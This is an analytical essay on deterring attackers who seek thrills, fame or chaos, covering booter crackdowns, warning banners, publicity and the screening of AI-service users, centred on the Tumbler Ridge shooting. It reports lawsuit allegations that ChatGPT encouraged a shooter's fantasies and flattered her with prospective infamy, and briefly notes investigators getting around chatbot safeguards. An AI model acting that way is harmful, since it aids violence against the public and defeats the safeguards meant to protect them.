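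Intel once took a similar view. It left motive out of its 2007 list of attacker types because it believed defences would be the same whether people attacked for fame or for money. According to Casey, its analysts changed their minds when they used the list to assess real risks. They found that motive narrowed down the likely targets and affected how long an attack would last. It could also suggest ways to prevent an attack, such as offering counselling to an angry employee.

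The analysts expanded their list of motives from four to ten. They also learned to separate a group's motive from those of its members, because the group's motive determines the target while the members' motives affect what happens. This distinction might explain why experts disagreed about Lapsus$. One member could have wanted money while another wanted fame, and the experts may have been looking at different people or different attacks.

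Casey describes only one company's experience and doesn't report whether Intel's predictions improved. He mentions a 60% reduction in time spent on risk management, but attributes it to defining threats consistently, which Intel could have done without adding motives.

A better answer to the objection is that a planner can work out what people with each motive would do and check the defences against all of them, without knowing why any particular person attacks. In the ranking example, the planner didn't need to identify an attacker to see that the water utility needed protection. A table based only on capability would have listed the chance of success and the effort, and the school would have come first on both. The planner would then have missed the thief's interest in the bank and the other attacker's interest in the water.

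Guesses about motive are more dangerous when planners use them to rule out scenarios. Even if no known group would want to poison a city, it would be reckless to ignore an attack that could do so, because a single member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual might be enough to carry it out. So for the worst outcomes, planners should decide whether a scenario stays in the threat model based on capability. Motive is more useful for working out where the attack would come and whether there would be anyone to negotiate with.

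## Whether such attackers can be deterred

There is a simple argument that threats are useless against people who attack for chaos. Deterrence works by making people expect to lose more from an act than they gain. These attackers expect no gain and don't fear loss, so defenders should concentrate on stopping their attacks.

Anyone who got nothing from an attack would be very easy to deter, so the claim that chaos-seeking attackers expect no gain weakens the argument that they can't be deterred. The attackers who are hard to deter get a reward that defenders can't take away and don't mind the penalty. Few of the attackers in the cases so far fit this description.

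The argument also covers only deterrence by punishment, which means threatening a penalty for an act. Defenders can also use deterrence by denial, which means making the act unlikely to succeed or to bring its reward. In the extended formula, punishment depends on q, the chance of being caught, and S, how severe the penalty seems. Denial lowers p, the chance of success, or v, the chance of recognition, or raises c, the effort required.

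### What each kind of attacker could lose

| Attacker | Main reward | Fear of punishment | What might deter them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrill seeker | Excitement of the attempt | Usually some | A real risk of capture, or tedious obstacles |
| Recognition seeker | Attention from an audience | Usually some, though capture can bring fame | Losing the audience |
| Person who hates society | Harm | Varies | A poor chance of success |
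| Person who would kill everyone | Harm, imagined beforehand | Little or none | A poor chance of success, if anything |

Fear of punishment seems fairly common, even among people who have done terrible things. Nikita Casap and the Finnish 16-year-old who stabbed girls at his school were both still making plans for later. Casap hoped to live a normal life in Ukraine after his murders, and the 16-year-old wanted the video back when he was released.

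For some thrill seekers, danger is part of the reward. One person told Brian Krebs that he enjoyed having to hide from the police. A slightly higher risk might make a hoax more exciting for someone like that. But he did hide, so he presumably didn't want the police to find him.

### Certainty and severity

Since the eighteenth-century philosopher Cesare Beccaria, writers on deterrence have distinguished the certainty of punishment from its severity. Most of the evidence suggests that certainty is the stronger deterrent. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the chance of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's later review, *Deterrence*, specifies that the certainty of apprehension deters, rather than the severity of whatever follows.

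The formula doesn't predict this, because doubling q and doubling S have the same effect on q·S. One explanation is that people act on what they believe about the law. According to the Office of Justice Programs, criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes. A legislature can therefore double a sentence without changing S for anyone who hasn't heard about it, but people are more likely to notice when the police visit a friend.

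The recognition seeker in the earlier example had a total of 8 + 3 − 2 − 6 = 3 and attacked. The 6 came from a 50% chance of a penalty that felt like a loss of 12. If they learned of a new law that made the penalty feel twice as bad, the total would fall to −3 and they would not attack.

Now suppose that the same person expects to die in the attack and no longer cares about living. No court will sentence them, so S is zero and the total is 9 under either law. The death penalty wouldn't change it either. (Even for murderers in general, the National Academy of Sciences found that research couldn't show whether capital punishment raises homicide rates, lowers them or has no effect.)

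A longer sentence could even increase the reward for an attacker who wants to be famous. Let q be the chance of being caught, A the value to the attacker of the extra recognition that capture brings, and S how bad the sentence feels to them. The prospect of capture then adds q·(A − S) to the expected value of the attack. Suppose the attack is worth 9 apart from capture, q is 0.5, A is 10 and S is 12, which makes the total 8. Prosecutors then ask for a much longer sentence. S rises only to 14, because either sentence would use up the attacker's youth, but the bigger trial raises A to 15, and the total rises to 9.5.

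It is unclear how often such attackers want to be punished. The closest real example is the people tied to 764 who bragged that the government ranked them alongside the Islamic State, but enjoying that label isn't the same as wanting to go to prison. Most swatters in the earlier cases made some effort to avoid arrest.

Prison has a use even if it deters nobody, since a prisoner can't easily make hoax calls. The National Institute of Justice says that prisons keep criminals off the street but that prison sentences are unlikely to deter future crime.

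### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

Most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime. Some of the best evidence about people who attack for little or no money comes from booters, websites that charge a fee to knock someone else's computer offline by flooding it with traffic (a denial-of-service attack). A subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month.

Booter owners want money, but many of their customers don't. These include gamers who knock opponents out of a match and teenagers who disrupt online exams. Some of them want revenge or an easy win rather than a thrill.

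Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, studied how the number of attacks changed after police and courts acted against this market. They had five years of records from decoy servers, which booters had unknowingly used to relay traffic to victims. They built a statistical model of how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and for seasonal changes such as the rise in attacks during school holidays. They then looked for periods when the count fell well below the model's estimate and checked what had happened just before.

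| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a teenager over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

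Collier and colleagues concluded that publicity about court cases had no consistent effect. Other events might have contributed to the fall after the Mirai sentencing by disrupting the market at the same time, and the effect varied greatly between countries. Closing many sites at once, or closing the forum where people found them, worked for longer.

Finding a fall in attacks and then searching for its cause is risky, because police act so often that some operation will usually fit the timing. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely. For example, the December 2018 seizures had almost no measurable effect on attacks against France, where many customers may use French-language booters and miss English-language news.

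In the Netherlands, attacks more than doubled for about four weeks after the Webstresser takedown. Dutch police had led the operation, and the researchers presume the increase was a reprisal. Police who threaten such attackers should expect a few of them to retaliate.

Small inconveniences may put off more customers than the threat of prison does. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of customers of the booter vDOS who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Bitcoin was available to all of them, but the rest apparently found switching too much trouble, or they found another booter.

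### A larger crackdown

The FBI seized another 49 booter addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake booters that took registrations and then displayed a warning, to make customers wonder which sites they could trust. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) combined several records of attacks with traffic to the seized sites and discussions among their users.

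The seizures in December cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, for about six weeks at most. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the true effect may have been smaller. The seizures in May had no clear effect. Over half of the sites seized in December returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in May did.

Customers were slower to come back, and the revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Attacks probably recovered quickly anyway because the two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, had survived both rounds. Vu and colleagues also suggest that the remaining visitors were a smaller and more committed group.

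Attitudes on one large hacking forum also changed. Five years earlier, users had mostly mocked the British police as unskilled. Now more of them thought an arrest was likely, and fewer claimed that booters were legal or that the police ignored them. But there were few posts, and people who are worried about arrest may stop posting about crime.

*Taking Down Booters*, by Cambridge researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper (2025), says that booters will probably never disappear, but that it would be a win if they became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers and gamers. That is a reasonable aim for defenders facing many bored people. But if minor obstacles turn casual attackers away, AI agents that can overcome those obstacles could bring the attackers back.

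### Police advertisements

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google advertisements that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The advertisements warned that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on British targets grew throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. On an index that put both countries at 100 in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British attacks began to rise again a few months after the campaign ended.

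Collier and colleagues believe that the booter scene depended on a widespread story that these attacks did little harm and were effectively legal. They think the advertisements worked by discrediting that story among newcomers, rather than by making people weigh up the risk of punishment. If they are right, the pessimistic argument leaves out people who will stop when they learn that what they are doing is a crime, even if they never estimate q or S.

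Later campaigns have not consistently reproduced this result. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven of them in six European countries, using data from the same source. It compared attacks in each country before and during the advertising with attacks in similar countries that had no campaign. Relative to the comparison countries, attacks fell by 36% in Portugal and rose by 30% during one Dutch campaign. The other five results were not statistically significant.

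One possible explanation is that British police were also visiting young suspects at home and inviting them to workshops during the original campaign. The visits may have caused much of the effect. The advertisements drew only 517 clicks in the first month, though deterring even a few customers could matter because a single customer can order many attacks.

The later study could also have missed a modest effect. In data from one booter, 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from inside the Netherlands. If advertisements had persuaded half of the Dutch attackers to stop, attacks on the country would have fallen by about 24%. The estimated fall in Denmark was larger, at 27%, and still wasn't statistically significant. Advertisements are cheap and might help, but police can't rely on them.

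### Warning people who have already broken in

Advertisements reach people before they attack. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) instead tested warnings on people who had already broken into a computer. They connected computers to the internet solely for intruders to attack. Some displayed a warning banner once an intruder got in, and others displayed no banner.

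Maimon and colleagues tested the effect of a warning banner on intruders in two experiments. The first used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768. The banner made visits shorter, though it didn't make intruders leave immediately or come back less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders limit what they do without giving it up. The banner shortened repeat visits less on computers with fast connections.

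A follow-up experiment casts doubt on whether shorter visits mean less damage. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that the warning banner had no significant effect on whether intruders looked around the computer or changed its file permissions, which control who can open a file. A banner also can't deter an automated program that doesn't read it, and Moneva and Leukfeldt note critics' objection that these studies couldn't tell such programs from people.

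According to START, a terrorism research centre in Maryland, Maimon didn't expect the findings to apply to the networks of governments and financial institutions, because more sophisticated hackers tend to attack those. The experiments also didn't record the intruders' motives, so one who left early might have been a nervous teenager or a thief who found nothing worth taking.

Warnings do seem to work in some settings. In another experiment that Moneva and Leukfeldt describe, some banners halved visits to a barely legal pornography site. Those visitors hadn't yet committed themselves to anything, whereas Maimon's intruders had already broken in.

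### Why young hackers start

The National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) draws on interviews with offenders, the agency's own intelligence and earlier research to describe how young people in Britain get into computer crime. The agency acknowledged that the number of interviews was relatively small. The average age of suspects and people arrested in its 2015 cybercrime investigations was 17 (Out-Law News, *Availability of hacking tools encouraging cyber crime, says NCA report*), compared with 37 in its drugs cases and 39 in its fraud cases (Professional Security).

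The NCA found that young people drawn into cybercrime wanted to complete a challenge, feel a sense of accomplishment and prove themselves to their peers. Money was not the main motive for most of them. Fox News' *Young adults drawn to life of cybercrime, report says* quotes a man who broke into an American government website: "I did it to impress the people in the hacking community".

The hackers also thought the risk of being caught was low. They rarely discussed the law on their forums, and generally dismissed it when somebody raised it. Several interviewees said they hadn't considered the police until someone they knew or had heard of was arrested. This fits the research on certainty of punishment. Underestimating the risk is also quite different from not fearing loss, because a person who hasn't thought about prison may be very frightened of it when a police officer turns up.

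The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) found that some gamers who used booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, didn't know they were committing a crime. Many had first come across the attacks as victims, then tried them out to take revenge or win games. Of 67 young people involved in such attacks, eight went on to more serious computer crime. Recognition and a sense of belonging were probably important reasons for going further.

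### Steering them elsewhere

British police try to divert such people before they get into more trouble. An officer visits, explains the law and helps the person find a legal use for their skills, such as a competition, a course or a job in computer security. This affects several parts of the formula. The visit makes the person think they are more likely to be caught. A competition offers some of the same excitement and applause without the risk, which makes an attack less attractive by comparison.

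The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) followed 1,041 people whom police forces had referred to the scheme between December 2017 and April 2025. By September 2025, six of them (0.58%) had a proven computer offence after their referral, and 144 (13.8%) had a proven offence of any kind.

The agency makes no causal claim, because it had no comparison group. It compared the 0.58% with a survey in which 1.14% of teenagers admitted to persistent computer offences, but people admit to far more offences in surveys than the police prove. It also compared the 13.8% with official reoffending rates of 26% for adults and 33% for juveniles. Those rates describe people already in the justice system, whereas many people referred to the scheme had little previous contact with the police. Most of Gordon's virus writers stopped, or seemed likely to, without any scheme.

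Staff told the National Crime Agency that people who commit computer crime for money need different help from what the scheme offers, and the agency suggested adding a separate track for them and keeping the existing one for people led by curiosity. Of 15 people with an earlier fraud offence, 40% committed another offence of any kind, compared with 13% of everyone else. That group is tiny, and people with earlier convictions for violence reoffended at an even higher rate. Still, this is weak evidence that people who hack for fun may be easier to keep from reoffending than people who hack for money.

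Collier and colleagues cite a study of online drug markets in which revenue appeared to rise after widely reported sentences, perhaps because the coverage worked as advertising. They saw no such rise among booters. Drug dealers have an income to protect and customers who want the product, while a gamer who wants to annoy an opponent can easily find something else to do.

### Withholding the audience

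Someone who attacks for recognition should be easier to deter if nobody will notice the attack. With the earlier numbers, the recognition seeker's total is 10v + 3 − 2 − 6, where v is the chance of recognition, so they attack only if v is above 50%. Cutting that chance from 80% to 30% would lower the total from 3 to −2, even if the law and security stayed the same.

Publicity may also encourage other people to attack. Security Management's *Violence for the Sake of Violence* describes online communities that study past mass killings obsessively and celebrate the killers as "saints". It discusses two school shootings, one in Wisconsin in December 2024 and one in Nashville the following month, in which a 17-year-old boy killed a student and himself. Both attackers seem to have been strongly influenced by earlier killers and preoccupied with joining them.

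Imitation is hard to prove. An attacker who writes a predecessor's name on a gun has clearly chosen a model, but might have attacked without one. Attacks that come close together may do so by chance. If the roughly 73 American plots and attacks of 2025 had been scattered over the year at random, the chance of another in the week after any given one would still have been about 75%. To show imitation, researchers would need to find more clustering, or more similarity in methods, than chance would produce.

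Campaigners have asked the media to give attackers less attention. The parents of a man killed in the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, founded No Notoriety, which asks news organisations to limit their use of attackers' names and photographs. After a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, vowed never to say his name.

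Whether withholding an attacker's name works as a deterrent depends on whose attention the attacker wants. Steve Crimando, who trains threat assessors, told Security Management that these attackers want to be revered within a small online community, not necessarily known to the world. Newspapers have little control over that community. Its members can find the name without them, and may share it more eagerly if officials try to suppress it.

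Suppose that 6 of the 10 units of recognition come from the online community and 4 from the general public, and that a news blackout cuts the chance of public recognition from 80% to 20%. The recognition seeker's total falls from 3 to 0.6, which is still positive, so they attack. If the public supplied 6 units and the community 4, the total would fall to −0.6, so they wouldn't attack. If Crimando is right, many recent attackers are closer to the first case.

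Defenders can sometimes reduce what attackers gain from the smaller audience in other ways. Platforms can remove the footage and the fan pictures. If police recognise a hoax, the swatter has nothing impressive to replay, though the listeners may have enjoyed the call anyway. Researchers who listen in can warn the target, and if this happens often enough, swatters will start to see inviting an audience as dangerous, but without one they lose much of the reward.

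Withholding publicity can also do harm, because naming an attacker can bring witnesses forward and the public needs enough information to judge whether the police missed something. But journalists can report police failures and the victims' stories without running the attacker's chosen photograph or quoting the manifesto. Leaving these out is worthwhile even if the evidence that it deters attackers is weak, because the public loses little of value. It doesn't justify spending less on other defences.

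### People who accept death

The threat of punishment does almost nothing to deter a person who really expects to die. Denial might still deter them, because being willing to die doesn't make someone willing to fail. In the earlier example, an attacker who wanted only harm and had a 5% chance of success had to value the harm at more than 160 for the attack to seem worthwhile. Without any fear of punishment, only the effort counts, and that figure falls to 40. But if defenders can cut the chance of success to 1%, it rises to 200, which is higher than when the attacker feared prison.

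Defences deter attackers only if the attackers notice them and judge their chances sensibly, and someone in despair may do neither. A person who mainly wants to die, or to make a gesture, may not need the attack to succeed. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs destroyed no embryos, and nobody knows whether he would have considered that a failure.

Preparing an attack takes months, and few people stay willing to die throughout that time. Casap had talked about suicide but had also planned an escape. Helping someone through a crisis can therefore prevent an attack that no threat would have deterred, and it is worth doing for the person's own sake. Nobody has to decide whether the person is a nihilist, an extremist or neither in order to help.

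Friends, relatives and teachers usually have the first chance to notice a potential attacker. The National Crime Agency found that schools and local police were better than its own investigations at identifying skilled young hackers, probably because parents and teachers know them personally. For potential killers, Crimando's list of warning signs includes worshipping earlier attackers, buying tactical equipment, and letting slip ideas about destroying oneself or others. A parent might see a parcel arrive or overhear a remark that an official would not.

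Some would-be attackers are so isolated that nobody sees the warning signs, and much of their talk takes place in closed chat groups whose members may urge them on. Crimando warns that many threat assessors aren't yet familiar with this kind of attacker. Many harmless teenagers are fascinated by murderers or say alarming things, so a concerned conversation is a better first response than an arrest. People are also more likely to report a friend if they expect the friend to get help.

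If nobody notices an attacker in time, defences have to make the attack fail. They can do this even if they deter no one, since a locked door stops someone who never considered whether it would be locked. But some defences work much better than others. Collier and colleagues cite a study of aircraft hijackings between 1931 and 2003 that found that metal detectors and tougher enforcement significantly reduced the number of hijackings, while tighter screening of baggage and customers did not.

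## Controlling access when motive cannot be seen

When neither threats nor persuasion stops an attacker, defenders can still try to keep them from getting the necessary tools. Whoever reviews requests to use a powerful AI model or order a piece of DNA usually knows little more about the applicant than a name, a payment card and the request itself, and none of these reveals what the applicant wants.

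### Why following the money fails

Many methods of catching criminals depend on money. Banks flag odd transfers and police trace ransoms. Officials who vet people for secret work ask about debts, because someone in debt may be tempted to sell secrets. An attacker who doesn't want material gain receives no payment, and may have no debts and no criminal record.

Attackers who want chaos still spend money. Nikita Casap, for example, had paid towards a drone and explosives. A seller can check every buyer of an explosive ingredient without knowing why they want it, but this works only for goods that few people buy. It doesn't work for chatbot subscriptions, which many people buy and which cost an attacker the same as anyone else.

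Defenders have five other kinds of control. The test for each is whether it would stop someone with a clean record and no financial motive.

| Control | How it works | Would it stop this person? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit a capability for everyone | The tool refuses a task, or its maker doesn't release it | Yes, if the limit holds |
| Verify users and give them tiers of access | Only people who prove who they are get the riskier functions | Only if they can't qualify |
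| Monitor use | Software and staff look for signs of an attack | Only if they show such signs |
| Report to police | A company passes on what it has seen | Only if police act in time |
| Make the harm smaller | Backups, vaccines, careful police procedures | No, but the attack achieves less |

Limiting everyone's access removes the need to judge motive, but harmless users lose something too. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The restrictions cover detailed comparisons of how much harm different attackers did. This may annoy historians, but admirers of mass killers also use such comparisons to rank the killers. Limits can also fail, as they did when GAO investigators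 got around four chatbots' safeguards.

Reducing the harm doesn't depend on motive either. If a streaming service can restore 46,812 cancelled accounts in an hour, a boy who cancels them achieves little, and he may not bother if he knows that in advance.

### A billion users and a thousand attackers

Monitoring is harder than it sounds because attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion people use an AI service and 1,000 of them would use it for an attack. Suppose also that a screen catches 99% of these attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless users, which would be very accurate for software that has to infer intentions from text.

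The screen flags 990 attackers. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,999,000 harmless users, which produces about a million false positives. Only one flagged person in about 1,011 is an attacker.

In general, the chance that a flagged person is an attacker is

s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Here b is the share of users who are attackers, s is the share of attackers the screen catches, and f is the share of harmless users it flags. In the example, b is one in a million. For half of flagged users to be attackers, f would also have to be about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the screen's 0.1%.

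A second check helps a lot. Suppose trained staff review everyone the screen flags, and keep 90% of the attackers and 1% of the harmless people on the list. Suppose also that investigators carry out a third check that is equally accurate.

| Stage | Attackers on the list | Harmless people on the list | Chance that a listed person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in a million |
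| After the screen | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| After the second check | 891 | about 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
| After the third check | 802 | about 100 | 8 in 9 |

But the three checks together miss 198 attackers, while the screen alone misses 10. A million reviews at ten minutes each would also take about 167,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 100 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up.

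The table's figures also depend on the checks making independent mistakes. Staff who read only the text that misled the software may make the same mistakes it did. For example, both could flag a novelist's murder scene. If the reviewers wrongly kept 30% of the harmless people instead of 1%, the list would have 300,000 of them, and only about one person in 340 on it would be an attacker. A good second check needs new information, such as whether the person has bought a weapon or frightened their classmates. A chatbot company can't usually find this out, and many people wouldn't want it to.

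The harm a false positive does depends on how the company responds to it. If the chatbot declines to answer a million harmless people, they lose a little time. If armed police visited 10,000 of them, those people would face the same danger as victims of swatting. It makes sense to respond mildly to the first flag and involve the police only in the few cases that still look dangerous after closer review.

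Screening works least well against the rarest attackers, such as those who would kill everyone. If the billion users included ten attackers instead of 1,000, the first screen would flag about 100,000 harmless people for each attacker.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 a company had to answer for one of these decisions. Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at a nearby secondary school before killing herself. She wounded another 27 people, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

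Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without referring her to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and staff had then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. They banned her but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral.

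Some staff disagreed with that decision. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from a law firm critical of OpenAI, says about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University policy brief, also describe an internal debate and say the system had flagged her conversations several times that month.

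OpenAI gave two reasons for its high threshold. A spokesperson said the company wanted to balance privacy against safety and avoid the unintended consequences of referring too many people, according to CGTN (2026). The company also told a newspaper that a young person might be distressed if officers turned up unannounced. Both worries are reasonable, since a looser threshold could produce many false positives. But the employees had already singled out one account as bad enough to ban, so they were not choosing among a million strangers.

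The ban did little. After the police released Van Rootselaar's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and passed it to investigators. Banning someone without telling anyone else ends the conversation that worried staff, but it doesn't make the person less dangerous. It can also leave the company knowing less about what they are planning.

### What the lawsuits allege

Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. The province filed its case in California in September 2026, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 8 December, after a federal judge ruled that the details could be made public, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quotes from the chats. No court has yet decided whether the complaint's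 claims, described below, are true.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT engaged with Van Rootselaar's fantasies of mass violence for more than a year. It allegedly wrote a fake news story and an encyclopedia entry based on her wish to kill, and said that reaching a particular death toll would make her "infamous" and "worshipped". If that is accurate, the chatbot gave her some recognition in advance, as well as help with planning. Her motive remains unclear, but nothing made public so far suggests she wanted money.

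The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's threat assessment specialists urged the company to report the first account, and that its leaders refused because they feared that handing over the chats would expose OpenAI to enormous legal claims. OpenAI agrees that it did not report the account but says the case fell below its threshold. The internal messages from June 2025 could be better evidence of the company's reasons than either side's legal arguments.

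Families of the victims say OpenAI's safeguards against banned users who came back "did not exist", according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. In the letter, O'Leary describes a system for finding such users but admits that it missed this one. The families also blame the design of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI itself had found too flattering.

Someone outside OpenAI may also have known something. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy. They say she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, agreed to livestream the attack and agreed not to call the police, even after learning of the first two killings. If they are right, she was both Van Rootselaar's audience and someone who could have stopped her by calling the police.

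### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". By then the company had loosened its criteria for referrals. Staff no longer need to see a target, a method and a date in a conversation before they refer it, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

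OpenAI had begun revising the criteria some months before the letter, so part of the change may have come before the shooting. Looser criteria would have helped in this case only if someone had reviewed accounts banned under the old criteria. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders and a direct contact for the Canadian police, but not a review of old bans.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process much like the three checks in the example. Software flags a conversation, trained reviewers read it in context, and a few cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to other people.

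OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, Bot Mutiny reported. That is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the later checks must dismiss nearly everything the software flags. OpenAI gave no breakdown. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold is now too high or too low without knowing how many of the people it referred were dangerous and how many dangerous people it did not refer.

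### Whether companies should have to tell the police

JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes it as uncertain whether Canadian law required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. The government introduced a bill in June 2026 that responds to the shooting, but the bill would not require such reports.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to end the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people if the user expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. Companies would also have to disclose their criteria, "if any", for deciding whether to notify the police, and how often they did so. Because of the words "if any", a company could apparently comply by disclosing that it has no criteria.

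The bill covers attackers who have no political, religious or ideological purpose better than most laws do. Its definition of terrorism requires such a purpose, so it would exclude someone who kills for attention. But its rules on crisis services and police notifications depend only on what the user intends to do or is at risk of doing, so they apply without anyone having to establish a motive.

British Columbia had asked for a requirement to report violent content to police, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill lacked one, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The argument for a legal duty is that a company has its own reasons to stay quiet, including the fear of lawsuits, and shouldn't be left to weigh them against other people's lives.

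Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks a duty to report is possible but hard to write. Reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", she said in the Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She told 620 CKRM, a radio station, that a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If so, the law would not have changed what happened in June 2025, though a lower threshold for reporting might have, whether or not a law required it.

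Other critics worry that companies will report too much. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. That seems likely even without an explicit duty to report, because missing one killer would hurt a company far more than sending police to question a harmless user.

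The law professor Michael Geist (2026) prefers a law devoted to transparency, which would make companies fully disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Owen and Hayes would instead bring chatbots into a broader law on online harms. Disclosure would help to settle the argument over thresholds only if it covered results. The bill's rules on notifications require disclosure of their number and circumstances, but not of what the police found. Members of Parliament could still add that requirement when the committee turns to amendments, which MediaPolicy.ca expects in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

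### When companies do report

Reporting a user to law enforcement has worked at least once. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and within weeks he was threatening to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and police arrested him in May. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

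Police arrested a US man after OpenAI reported that he had told ChatGPT he planned to kill a woman. It is unclear whether he would have killed her. He told the chatbot he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to the South Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The police didn't have to rely on his chats alone, because the woman had saved screenshots of his harassment. Their case was also easier than Tumbler Ridge would have been, because he named a victim and a deadline, whereas someone who hates people in general may never name anyone.

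Other referrals look less certain. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling the chatbot Claude about her violent ideas. In *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), the San Francisco Focal found at least nine police reports that Anthropic had filed that year over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats made to Claude, and the company gave police the users' identities even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

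Anthropic may have been right to be careful, since its employees would have been the victims. But the two companies' records suggest that the threshold depends partly on who is in danger. A company will naturally take a threat against its own office more seriously than a vague threat against an unfamiliar town. An outside standard could correct for this.

Futurism raised a more awkward objection when it asked what would stop a swatter from impersonating someone and making threats to a chatbot to send police to that person's home. Every system for reporting danger can be used against an innocent person, as emergency lines already have been. Police who receive a referral should therefore check whether the person named on the account made the threats, and should try talking to that person before sending officers with rifles. These precautions would also protect the novelists and angry teenagers.

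### Verified access

Some capabilities are useful to both defenders and attackers. For example, a program that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help an attacker wreck them. Developers can give the public a restricted version and offer the full one only to people they have vetted.

In a typical scheme, a user proves their identity and perhaps their employer, explains what they need, and gets access to functions that the ordinary model refuses. The developer logs what the user does and can withdraw access. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme of this kind for cybersecurity, in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws.

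An identity check can't detect a wish to cause chaos. Someone with a steady job, a passport and no convictions would pass, and so would most laboratory and security company staff. But the check makes attackers easier to identify and catch, and knowing this should deter thrill seekers who want to avoid a trial. It won't deter a person who expects to die, and a recognition seeker may be glad to have their real name on record.

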